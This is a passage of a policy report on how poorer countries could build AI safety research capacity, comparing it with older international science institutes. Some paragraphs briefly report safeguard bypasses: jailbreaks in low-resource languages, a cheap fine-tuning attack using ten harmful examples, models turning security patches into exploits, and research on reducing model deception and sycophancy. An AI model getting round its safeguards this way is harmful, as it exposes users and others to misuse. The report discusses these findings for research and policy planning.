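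Colombia has some of the most detailed evidence on scientists, because its government keeps an online database of researchers' CVs. United Nations University's *From brain drain to brain bridges*, by Rodrigo Ito and colleagues, follows over 19,000 Colombian scientists from 1990 to 2021. Scientists who had never studied abroad were 12 percentage points more likely to publish with a foreigner if they worked with a Colombian who had taken a doctorate abroad. The link was stronger when that person still lived abroad or moved back and forth than when they had come home for good.

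The researchers then removed every paper that the scientist at home, the mobile Colombian and a foreigner had written together, and the effect almost vanished. Few of the scientists at home had gone on to work with foreigners on their own, so the contacts lasted only while the mobile Colombian stayed involved.

This seems to contradict Fry and Ganguli, who found that African scientists published more even on papers without the returnee. The difference may be that Fry and Ganguli studied returnees who had moved into the same institution, whereas the United Nations University team grouped returnees with people who had stayed abroad. A colleague at the same institution can more easily make introductions, help with grant applications and teach a technique over several years than one on another continent. Neither study tested this explanation directly. The Colombian scientists who found mobile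 partners may also have already been more ambitious.

The Colombian team advises governments to relax strict return conditions and pay for short visits and joint projects with emigrants. That makes sense for a country like Colombia, which has thousands of researchers at home for the emigrants to work with. But it may not suit poorer countries, where Kahn and MacGarvie found that having the scientist in the country made the most difference. Both could be right if return matters most where there are few scientists, and networks matter more once there is a community to connect.

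Small countries have the hardest time under either approach. Salam found only about ten physicists in some countries. If one of those countries lost three of them, well within the range that Batista and colleagues report, the other seven might all work on different problems, and the three abroad would have nobody at home to write papers with.

Sending those three home would not be enough either. Fry and Ganguli had to drop 65 of their 244 returnees from the main analysis because they could find no suitable colleagues at the institutions those scientists joined, which were too small or had nobody publishing on related diseases. Any return rate would count those 65 as successes, but nobody has measured whether they helped anyone else do research.

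## Who can do AI safety research outside the leading AI countries?

The returning scientists in Fry and Ganguli's study helped their colleagues because those colleagues already had posts and worked on the same diseases. Few non-frontier states have even one such group in AI safety. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) records an event at the February 2026 AI summit in India, where Abhishek Singh, a leader of the Indian government's AI programme, said that some institutions had limited expertise. India is better placed than most. At the same event, Urvashi Aneja, founder of the Indian research group Digital Futures Lab, said that many poorer countries were unlikely to have their own safety institute in the near term.

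Several international bodies now offer to include countries outside the leading AI states. They can give a country three things: a seat at their meetings, training for its people, and the capacity to do research at home. At older science institutes, some countries have had one of these without the others. Most ICGEB members have a seat on the board but no ICGEB laboratory, and Brazilian physicists worked at CERN for decades before their government had any status there.

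### What does the research need?

Some safety research needs little equipment. Anyone with an internet connection can ask a chatbot for dangerous help in Swahili and record whether it refuses. In a November 2026 brief, a scientific panel set up by the United Nations found that people can bypass AI systems' safety protections more easily in some languages with little digital text. UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* reports that the panel also found large gaps in how well the systems perform in many such languages. Countries can measure these gaps if native speakers help to write the tests.

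A good test in a local language takes more than translating an English one. Rachel Sibande of the Gates Foundation said that in some local languages, the usual phrase for a pregnant woman's waters breaking translates literally as "thrown away water", so a health chatbot could miss an emergency. To test for this, researchers would collect the phrases patients use, ask local midwives for the right advice, and count how often each model gives the wrong advice. Most of the cost is people's time. But there is a lot to do, since Africa has more than 2,000 documented languages and the Masakhane African Language Hub, which builds language tools, works on 50 of them.

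Other research needs a model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Researchers use them to study how the model works inside or how retraining changes its behaviour. Anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, but researchers also need compute, meaning specialised chips and time on them, and most of the world's AI chips are in the United States and China. Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026) reports that the UN panel thought countries could adapt open models at modest cost with rented compute and carefully chosen local data. The panel said that data could be reused the most and attracted the least investment.

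The best open-weight models are very large. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026). Even at half a byte per parameter, the model needs 1.4 terabytes of memory, so a university would have to buy or rent several of the most expensive chips just to run it. Many more laboratories can run smaller open models, which are good enough for a lot of research on how training affects behaviour but less useful for finding out what the strongest models can do.

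Access to open models could also shrink. Chatham House, a London think tank, cites a Financial Times report that Chinese agencies had discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu whether foreigners should be able to download their models' parameters. If downloads were restricted, foreign laboratories could keep the copies they already had but might not get newer models. Outsiders' access to American companies' closed models depends on what the companies or their government allow.

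Poorer countries may find it harder to keep trained people than machines. Some graduates of the AI master's course at AIMS went straight to research posts in Canada or to doctorates in Europe and North America. Safety specialists will probably be drawn abroad too, because most of the companies and government institutes that employ them are in rich countries. Training more of them will do little for research at home unless universities or public bodies there can hire them. The UN panel similarly wrote that compute, models and training numbers give only a partial picture, and that countries also need expertise, data and effective institutions.

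### Ten members, one of them African

Governments with experience testing AI models work together in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which was called the International Network of AI Safety Institutes until December 2025. Its members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. The United Kingdom is its coordinator for 2026.

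The network's members were the same in February 2026, when NIST, the US standards agency, published *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), and that summer, when they met in Seoul. Kenya is the only African member. Philip Thigo, Kenya's technology envoy, said in February that Kenya was also the only member from the Global South.

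The network's main work is to agree on how to test AI models. *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, sets out eight points of agreement that the members published after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025. For example, testers should decide what they want to find out before they design a test, report their methods so that others can repeat it, and estimate how uncertain the results are. They should also consider different languages and cultures, because safeguards may work differently in different places.

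In Seoul the members presented their first full guide, which is for testers outside government and the AI companies. It covers how to choose tests, compare results and find errors. It also covers elicitation, the effort a tester makes to get the best performance out of a model. A tester who gives a model poor instructions may wrongly conclude that it can't do something dangerous. A university in Accra can use the guide without Ghana being a member.

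UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) also lists three papers by individual members:

- Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software around a model.
- Canada's argued that testers should publish as much as they can, but hold back details that could help someone build a weapon.
- France's advised testers with little money to start from the decision their work will inform, run light tests first, and go further only if those find something.

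The French paper is probably the most useful of the three for a poorer country.

None of the three papers is by Kenya. Kenya did contribute to a joint test in 2025 of models' safeguards in ten languages, including Swahili. Most of the other members could not have done the Swahili testing well without help from Swahili speakers. Three papers are a small sample, and a member can influence a shared guide without writing a paper. But the published work suggests that the members with established institutes do most of the writing.

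The network connects institutes its members already have. Membership gives Kenya contacts with people who test models elsewhere and a say in how they do it, but it doesn't create a laboratory in Nairobi. ICTP's associate scheme had a similar limit, since it helped only physicists who already had a university post.

### India and the civil-society network

India announced an AI safety institute in January 2025, with universities and research institutes sharing the work. It is not a member of the network, but it has gained influence partly by hosting a summit in February 2026, where the network's members planned to meet. Singh said there that AI companies had promised to share data on how people use their models and to develop tests of how well the models perform in different languages. The usage data would be valuable because outside researchers can test a model but can't normally see what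 millions of people ask it.

These promises, the New Delhi Frontier AI commitments, may be hard to enforce. Amir Banifatemi, chief responsible AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, told the meeting that companies did not build safety into their financial planning and that "there is no penalty of not being safe".

Five organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI at the summit, where it was listed in the programme as the Global South AI Safety Research Network. They are Digital Futures Lab, the Centre for Responsible AI at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center for AI Governance, the Brazilian institute ITS Rio, and International Innovation Corps. Other research and civil-society groups from Asia, Africa and Latin America have joined them. Governments are not members, although Singh's team helped develop the idea.

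Aneja announced five projects for the first year:

1. tests of how models perform in several languages
2. a classification of the ways AI harms people because of their gender, to improve records of incidents
3. guidance for governments that buy AI systems
4. better methods of evaluation, starting with effects on jobs
5. a study of whether AI tools give doctors what they need

The third project may matter most. A non-frontier state can rarely regulate a foreign developer directly, but it can refuse to buy a product that fails local tests, and hospitals and schools buy a lot of software. Purchasing decisions therefore give the network's other tests a practical use, though a ministry would still need staff who could understand the results.

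Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, spoke at the launch. She asked how groups could extend careful local testing to thousands of languages and keep it going. Microsoft committed to investing in infrastructure and sharing data. Company support could help, but it creates the same conflict of interest as in the AIMS master's course.

Most of this work is about harm from systems people already use, not the dangerous abilities that the British institute tests for. Thigo wanted "safety" to cover environmental damage, bias and misinformation as well. By that definition, many groups in poorer countries already do safety research, but far fewer study dangerous abilities or loss of human control.

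Poorer countries care about more than the first kind. Participants at a summit in Barbados in November 2026 urged support for an international effort to keep the most capable models under human control, according to the country's prime minister, Mia Mottley.

### The UN's panel and its promised fund

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 experts are co-chaired by Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist. The panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, days before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. It assesses other researchers' findings and does not run its own tests.

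The report covered seven subjects, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that science could not guarantee that AI would not cause catastrophic harm as its abilities grew. The panel warned that governments that wait for firm proof of a danger may have no time left to deal with it.

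Experts from outside the frontier states helped describe the risks by writing the report, which gave them more influence than attending a conference would. But a shared text can become vague. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objects that the definition of AI that the 40 experts agreed on hardly mentions the people who build the systems. He thinks this makes it harder to hold companies responsible, although he credits the panel with saying elsewhere that design and deployment decisions cause most harm.

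Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments want assessments that take account of politics, while scientists need freedom from politics to be credible. He argues that institutions lose their authority when they lose this balance.

The panel published its brief on capacity-building just before the summit that the UN and the Barbadian government held in Bridgetown on 23 November. The panel argued that a country can benefit from AI without building a frontier model, by using existing systems, adapting open ones or building its own for a single task. It found documented benefits from such specialised tools in health and farming. The advice is sensible for most poorer countries, but it concerns the use of AI more than research on its dangers.

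More than 250 people from governments, companies, safety institutes, universities and civil society attended the summit, according to Xinhua's Chinese service. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, wanted countries to get better at testing whether AI systems work safely in local conditions. He also asked governments to agree within a year on a shared framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He leaves office at the end of December 2026, so his successor would have to finish that work.

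Participants proposed shared regional pools of graphics processing units, the chips that do most AI work, paid for by governments, companies and philanthropies. Researchers could use the chips over the internet, whereas SESAME's users often have to travel to Jordan. As with SESAME, someone would have to pay for electricity and repairs every year. Chips also go out of date much faster than a synchrotron does.

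The summit's call to action urged governments, companies, financial institutions and foundations to invest more in AI capacity in poorer countries. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) reports no sums pledged. Caixin Global (2026) reported in July that the UN would soon propose a global AI development fund, and that over 20 countries had joined a UN network for building AI capacity. Nine African governments had already each paid about $2 million into the scholarship fund that icipe manages, together more than the money on record for either UN plan.

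### A new organisation in Shanghai

China has offered poorer countries the largest training programme so far. Its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and a year later 29 states signed an agreement to create it. They included Brazil, Ethiopia, Indonesia, Kazakhstan, Pakistan, Russia and Senegal. The organisation is in Shanghai and is not part of the UN, although Guterres attended the signing.

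China Central Television reported that eight more states signed at the end of July: Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. On 6 November, China became the first to ratify the agreement. According to Xinhua, China's foreign ministry said three days later that there were 38 founding members and that China would work to bring the organisation into operation. Like ICGEB, WAICO may take a long time to open after signing, though so far it has moved much faster.

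Under the agreement, WAICO is an independent organisation of governments that promotes cooperation on AI and its "beneficial, safe and fair" development, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). It also covers the organisation's structure, its decision-making and the terms of membership. Officials told Xinhua that there would be three lines of work:

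1. building AI capacity through training, technical cooperation and joint research
2. matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it, and supporting open-source software
3. helping the UN with its goals for AI and development

The officials added that members would remain free to work with other countries and that joining would place no unnecessary limits on their AI development. These terms make it easier for states to join, but they also suggest that WAICO won't require China or any other member to open its models to inspection.

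Caixin Global reported that China promised 5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, along with centres for applying AI with regional groups such as the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN), and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. ICTP admitted about 4,800 people a year to its short courses, conferences and research visits between 2013 and 2023, so it took in about as many people each year as China promised to train in five.

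The places could differ greatly in value, since a week's seminar for officials and a two-year master's degree would each count as one. China has not promised that any particular share of them will be in safety research. The weather system and the centres are about using AI. Joint research could go further if the projects include laboratories in the members' own countries.

Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Slovak institute that studies Asia, writes in *China’s World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026) that little is known about WAICO's funding or how it will work. She thinks it mostly repackages projects that China already runs with individual countries. Asia Times also notes that few details of the plan were public in 2025, but considers the signed agreement real progress.

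Italy hosts the Trieste institutes and pays most of their bills. In 1984 it could block a compromise on ICGEB's site even though each country had one vote. China is in a similar position at WAICO, as the host and the first to make pledges, so it will probably have more influence than any formal voting rule suggests. It also has a commercial interest that Italy lacked, because Chinese companies are among the main suppliers of AI.

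The table shows how these four bodies differ in what they offer poorer states.

| Body | A seat | Training | Capacity to do research |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Network | Kenya only | Public guides for testers | Depends on each member's own institute |
| Global South Network for Trustworthy AI | Research groups, not governments | Learning through shared projects | Adds projects to groups that already exist |
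| UN panel | Individual experts from every region | None of its own | Reviews research done elsewhere |
| WAICO | Most of its 38 founding states | 5,000 places promised by China | Joint research planned |

Only the Global South network had its own research projects for people in poorer countries to work on, and it had the least official backing. The other three mainly offer them advice, courses or a chance to express their views.

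### Whose interests do they serve?

Critics say the International Network leaves out most of the people AI affects. Thigo called the Global South network "timely but also late" because poorer countries had no part in the main discussions of safety. The US agency NIST said that its centre for AI testing takes part in the International Network to promote innovation, "reflect American values" and "counter authoritarian influence", and that it would keep advocating for American interests. A poorer state that wants good relations with both Washington and Beijing may find the International Network awkward to join.

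The network's defenders can reply that members must be able to test models before they can agree on how to test them. Ten governments can also settle technical details faster than a hundred, and everyone else can read the result. These are fair reasons to keep the group small for drafting standards, but weaker reasons to have only one African member, since safeguards also need testing in languages other than Swahili.

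WAICO's critics worry more about what members will adopt along with the help. Michael Caster of ARTICLE 19, a group that defends free expression, thinks China wants to make its own approach to AI seem normal, including state control of information. He argues that training officials and setting technical standards can do this gradually, even if WAICO never replaces any other body. WAICO's functions include harmonising technical standards, according to *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026) from the RCC, an association of mostly post-Soviet communications authorities.

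Shinan Hao, who teaches international relations in Shanghai, compares WAICO to the Belt and Road Initiative, through which China has built ports, railways and power plants abroad. In Eco-Business' *China-led AI bloc could narrow digital divide, expand global influence*, he predicts that countries that use Chinese models and standards will become more closely tied to China, and that rivalry with the United States could pressure them to choose a side. But he expects ASEAN countries to gain from having two suppliers compete for their business.

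Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University in Beijing, calls the idea that China is using training to impose its values "a far-fetched fantasy" and says China would welcome American help with the training. WAICO's members have practical reasons to join, whatever they think of China's politics. Blablová, though sceptical of WAICO, thinks China may look like the steadier partner because American policy on foreign access to AI models keeps changing. Chatham House thinks low prices and open-weight models make China's offer attractive.

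Both governments have strategic aims. India's World, an Indian foreign-policy magazine, describes Washington as favouring trusted partners and conditional access, and Beijing as welcoming almost everyone but encouraging them to use Chinese models and standards. The training can still be useful despite these aims, just as ICTP's courses were useful even though Italy had an interest in Trieste.

A more useful test is whether researchers can publish results that embarrass the country helping them. According to Blablová, studies have found that some leading Chinese models are easier to trick into unsafe answers than comparable Western ones. If WAICO's trainees could test those models and publish the results, they would improve safety for everyone who uses them. Caster's concerns about state control of information give some reason to doubt that they could. The same test should apply to American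 and European funders, including companies that support research on their own products.

Joining several bodies also takes time that small countries may not have. Balaraman Ravindran, who heads the Centre for Responsible AI in Madras, noted in February that safety networks were starting in Africa, in China and through the UN at the same time. If a country has five people who can test a model, and two of them are always travelling to meetings, it loses much of its research capacity.

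Ravindran wanted the networks to coordinate and to concentrate on problems that cross borders. Swahili safety tests would be a good place to start, because one set would serve both Kenya, which belongs to the International Network, and Tanzania, which has signed up to WAICO.

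## Where does the comparison with older sciences fail?

Safety tests in local languages cost little, as theoretical physics did at ICTP. Other safety research depends on models that belong to private companies, and the US government has at times kept foreigners from using them. The older institutes are therefore a good guide to only some of the work. The main differences are cost, ownership, secrecy, pay, and the growing use of AI to do the research itself.

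### Cheap work and costly work

| Work | What it needs | Can a university in a poorer state do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Testing public chatbots in local languages | Native speakers and local experts | Yes |
| Recording harm that AI causes | Staff, and reports from hospitals, banks and police | Yes, and outsiders mostly can't |
| Retraining a model to see whether its safeguards survive | An open-weight model or a company's retraining service | Yes |
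| Measuring how well open-weight models can hack | Simulated networks and modest compute | Yes, once experts have built the networks |
| Studying the inner workings of the largest open-weight models | Several of the most expensive chips, bought or rented | Only with a large grant |
| Testing a company's unreleased model | The company's consent, and sometimes a government's | Hardly ever |
| Studying how large training runs produce dangerous behaviour | Thousands of chips | No |

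Some AI safety research costs almost nothing. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a commercial model through OpenAI's service for less than $0.20. Ten harmful examples were enough to weaken its safeguards. A department in Accra or Dhaka could have run the same experiment.

More demanding tests can also be affordable. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the British institute AISI had AI models attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines. It ran each model ten times and counted how many of the attack's 32 steps the model completed. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese model. Ten runs would cost about $460 and $12. Building the network would be harder for a small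 university, because it took experts.

Prices are also falling. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) puts the fall at 5- to 10-fold. Across these estimates, an institute that waits six months to run a test pays about 28% to 45% of the original price. But these are the prices of matching an old score, so an institute that always needs the newest model doesn't get these savings.

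Researchers who rely on open-weight models have to wait anyway. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compares each open-weight model with the first publicly available closed model to reach the same score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

The gap seems to be wider in hacking. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's newer GLM-5.3 was six to seven months behind in October. AISI had found a gap of four to seven months in July, for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, but it used different tests, so we can't conclude that the gap has grown. Both groups compared open models with closed ones that companies had released. Raschka points out that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models.

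How much a delay of three to seven months matters depends on the work. It matters little to a researcher studying why chatbots flatter their users, who can use a model several months old, but a lot to a government that wants early warning of new hacking abilities.

However, criminals can also download an open-weight model, and nobody can recall it after its release. For a bank in Nairobi, the best open-weight model may be more dangerous than a stronger closed model whose owner watches for misuse. Kenyan researchers can test the open model on the day it appears. Epoch AI's staff used GLM-5.3 to turn published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, for about $1,000 each. Epoch AI isn't a government body, and a competent university group could do similar work.

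An institute on ICTP's scale clearly couldn't repeat AI companies' large training runs. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. ICTP's budget for 2022 and 2023 combined, about $54 million, would cover roughly half a day of that, though much of the spending goes on serving customers. Gomes cites estimates that the United States has about three-quarters of the world's AI computing cluster performance and China about 15%, which leaves around a tenth for everyone else.

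Gomes also warns against expecting falling prices to solve this. Most of the savings come from running models that others have already trained. A country that can run a foreign model cheaply still can't train its own, and it may come to depend on the foreign company that provides it. The comparison with theoretical physics therefore holds for tests of released models and small experiments on open ones, which make up a large part of the field, but fails for research on how the strongest models come to behave as they do.

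### Companies own the models

The most capable AI models belong to a few companies, which decide who may use them and how. By contrast, nobody owned the theories that physicists discussed in Trieste, CERN must publish its results, and SESAME belongs to its member states.

*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), for example, describes Anthropic's latest release as two products with the same underlying model. Anyone can buy access to Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

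A hospital laboratory in Lagos could apply for Mythos, but Anthropic would decide whether to grant access. A university group that studies deception would not obviously fit either category. The difference matters because researchers who test Fable are testing the model and its safeguards together, so they learn little about what the model could do for someone who got past the safeguards.

Some governments' institutes get more access to AI models. Britain's AISI tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, and found some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. AISI can't compel companies to take part, so its access depends on their agreement. Britain is also a borderline example of a non-frontier state, because Google's main AI laboratory has its headquarters in London.

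The American government has much more power over these companies. VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*, reports that the National Security Agency (NSA), the main American code-breaking agency, examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. The NSA was also using versions of Mythos by August, according to Defense One (2026).

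There is no public evidence that poorer states without frontier AI developers get similar access to models. Kenya belongs to the International Network, but the network has no models of its own to share.

Even ordinary access can disappear quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within four days, the US Commerce Department had ordered it to stop foreigners from using them, after officials reportedly found ways round the safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic took both models offline to comply (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The department had lifted the restrictions by 30 June, after a review (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

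The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and the officials may have had good reasons. But a foreign researcher would have had to stop during an experiment. CERN, by contrast, gave Russian groups more than two years' notice before ending its cooperation with Russia. The directive also concerned foreign nationals, so on its face it covered a Nigerian doctoral student in California as well as a ministry in Abuja.

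Open-weight models avoid most of these problems. A researcher needs no permission to study one, and AISI notes that the developer can't later change or withdraw it, so other laboratories can repeat the work. An assessment of GLM-5.2 by the American government's testing centre, published by NIST, found that the model blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the American models used for comparison.

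Open models can even do safety work that closed ones refuse. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach after safeguards kept American models from helping.

The debate over restricting Mythos still matters for safety research, although Uren (2026), a cybersecurity writer, argued in June that progress in open-weight models had made it moot. Open-weight models remain several months behind, and a downloaded model doesn't come with everything a researcher might want. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) looked at sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the full recipe for its training data, without which it is hard to trace a model's bad behaviour to what it learned from. A Swiss public consortium is an exception, since it published the parameters, data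 and training code of its national model.

Access to open models could also narrow. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's parameters while it did safety work (Abdullahi, in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*). Axios reported in August that the US government seemed to be considering ways to regulate open models, though Mozilla says Washington has since debated a ban and decided against it.

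Companies were ahead in gene technology, as they are in AI, but ICGEB's scientists could do molecular biology without the companies' permission. An AI safety researcher may need a company's permission even to examine the system they want to study.

### Secrets

The clearest recent example of secrecy in AI research concerns encryption. VandeHei reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and the government's testing centre that they were making unexpectedly fast progress on mathematics that could help break encryption. Those conversations began in the summer of 2026 and stayed secret for months. The administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because intelligence officials feared that China could steal it.

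Accounts differ on whether the companies then paused. The Jerusalem Post's *NSA weights restrictions on AI code-breaking work* reports that, according to Reuters' sources, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all done so at the NSA's request. VandeHei thought it unclear whether all of them had. In a joint statement on 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic did not mention a pause (Anthropic, 2026). The two companies said they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet, had restricted access to the findings and would not publish their methods. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when, but they did not mention any other government.

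Banks and mobile-money services in poorer countries also depend on encryption. They can follow the public advice to move to newer standards that these weaknesses don't affect. But Anthropic, OpenAI and the American government haven't said which of today's standards are weak, or how weak, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat to the* (2026). A small country's cybersecurity team therefore can't tell which systems to fix first. It also started months later than officials in Washington, and even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to need until the first half of 2027 to move their own systems.

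Secrecy may still be in poorer countries' interest. If the companies had published the weaknesses in the summer, thieves could have used them against whoever was slowest to change, and governments with old computers and few engineers would probably have been among the slowest. Anthropic and OpenAI accept that some details should stay secret, but they argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. Both arguments are reasonable, and neither requires keeping other governments' security agencies uninformed, although each additional government told about a flaw could leak it.

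The rules may become stricter. Reuters' sources said the NSA was considering a first look at significant findings and security clearances for people in the AI industry who do sensitive cryptography. American clearances normally go only to US citizens, so requiring them would shut out most foreign researchers, including those who already work for the companies. Reuters could not find out whether the rules would be compulsory or how widely they would apply, and noted that governments have rarely used clearances to restrict theoretical science.

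Earlier institutes also excluded sensitive work, but they could usually do so by avoiding certain subjects. CERN's convention bars it from military work. ICTP taught theory that was easy to share because it was far from weapons design. In gene technology, the secrets were mostly commercial.

This approach works less well for AI safety, because an experiment that shows a model can break into a bank also shows how to do it. Researchers often can't know beforehand whether their results will be safe to publish. Anthropic published papers on weaknesses in two of the newer encryption algorithms but withheld its other findings in the same branch of mathematics.

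Much AI safety research doesn't require secrecy. Researchers can test whether a chatbot gives bad medical advice in Hausa without a security clearance. Studies of bias, flattery and faulty translation can be public, as can incident records and most methods for measuring uncertainty. The comparison with ICTP fails mainly for research on dangerous abilities, such as hacking and help with biological weapons.

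Secrecy may also be temporary. In the 1990s the American government tried and failed to control the spread of many advanced encryption programs. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* that such controls are hard because data, algorithms and trained models are easy to copy and share, whereas chips are physical objects that a government can keep from people. If they are right, poorer states will eventually get most ideas but will have more lasting trouble getting compute.

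### The pay gap

ICTP's evaluators thought its pay was competitive, but it was competing mostly with universities, whereas an AI safety institute competes with companies. In 2025 the British institute advertised technical posts at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, while Anthropic advertised research posts at more than $300,000, not counting shares. Mid-career professionals on the UN pay scale, which ICTP uses, take home very roughly $100,000 a year, tax-free. These figures are at least a year old, and company pay has probably risen since.

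A researcher at the British institute could therefore double her income or more by joining a company. Even the UN salary would be a large rise for a lecturer at an African public university. An international AI institute in Africa would probably lose its best people to companies and hire their replacements from nearby universities, much as critics say CGIAR's centres have done with plant breeders.

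The gap is less damaging than it looks, for two reasons. First, companies have few research posts, so most people who train in safety research will never get such an offer. Their alternatives are a doctorate abroad or a job in the local software industry, and an institute can compete with those. Second, emigration harms the home country less in this field than in crop science, because a Ghanaian who makes a model safer in San Francisco also makes it safer for the people who use it in Accra.

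But Ghana would still lose someone who could tell its health ministry whether to trust the product. A company's employee can't easily do that job, wherever she lives, because she has an interest in the answer. Governments need some people who can test a model and don't work for its maker, and the pay gap makes them hard to keep.

Core funding would help, because researchers value a five-year contract like ICTP's more than a slightly higher salary on a two-year grant. A UN body could not match company salaries, so an institute would have to attract people with secure posts, freedom to publish and interesting work at home.

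### Should institutes still train researchers?

Every institute in this report assumed that research needs trained people. AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks by themselves, now do some safety research. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues at Anthropic had agents try to reduce ten measurable faults in small open models, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

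Experiments on small open models are among the few kinds of technical safety research that non-frontier states can easily afford. If AI agents do them better, a four-year doctorate spent learning to run them could be out of date before the student finishes. The older institutes could move slowly. ICGEB took six years to open a laboratory, but the skills its trainees learned stayed useful for decades.

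The agents had a good deal of help, though, because people had already decided what counted as a failure and how to measure it. The faults were well characterised, as the paper's title indicates. Someone still has to notice a new problem and work out a test for it.

Judging which research is worth doing also seems to be hard for AI. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested whether models could choose the better of two safety proposals, using 92 pairs. The best model agreed with experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with three newer models, two scored near chance and one below it. Epoch AI's own tests that month gave similar results. It gave six models, including the two strongest, real tasks from its staff's work, and none met the standard it expects of an employee.

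These tests are small, and AI abilities have improved quickly in other areas, so a country shouldn't plan on judgement staying scarce for twenty years. Researchers usually learn to recognise a good experiment by running many poor ones, so if agents run all the experiments, students may never develop the judgement that is supposed to justify training them.

Local knowledge is probably a safer contribution for poorer states to offer. An agent can write a thousand test questions, but it may miss a phrase like the one Sibande described for a pregnant woman's waters breaking. Mozilla describes a broadcaster in northern New Zealand that builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, under a licence that keeps the recordings with the communities that gave them. An outside company might have collected the recordings faster, but the communities might not have agreed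 to give them. The same will often be true of medical records, police reports and accounts of fraud.

Companies can hire local experts too, so local knowledge doesn't guarantee that the work stays in the country. But a minister deciding whether to buy a system for every hospital still needs independent advice.

Agents could also help the people Salam worried about most, such as a lone researcher in a country with no other AI specialists. She could have agents write code, search the literature and criticise drafts, at a cost that is falling every year. They wouldn't introduce her to funders or collaborators, which seems to be much of how returning scientists helped their colleagues in Fry and Ganguli's study. But they might let a group of three do the work of ten, and most non-frontier states can hope only for small groups.

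Relying on agents is risky because the strongest ones run on company servers, and the June directive showed that foreigners can lose access to them within days. A group that can do the research without them, even slowly, or run a weaker open-weight model on its own machines could carry on. This is a good reason to keep teaching the mathematics and programming behind AI, even if graduates rarely do that work by hand. They also need that training to tell whether an agent's results are right.

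Training people is therefore still worthwhile, but in different skills. Courses should spend less time on running standard experiments and more on choosing questions, designing tests, checking what AI agents produce and explaining the results to officials. Short courses for people who already work in a hospital, a regulator or a university are less risky than long doctorates, because those people will be useful even if their technical training goes out of date.

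## How could a multilateral AI safety institute be designed on this record?

*International AI Institutions*, a literature review, groups 49 proposals for new international AI bodies under seven models, from panels that assess the science to agencies that enforce rules. Two of the models, joint research and the sharing of benefits or access, resemble what the older science institutes do. The review leaves open how a new body should vote and how centralised it should be, and the older institutes have a long record on both.

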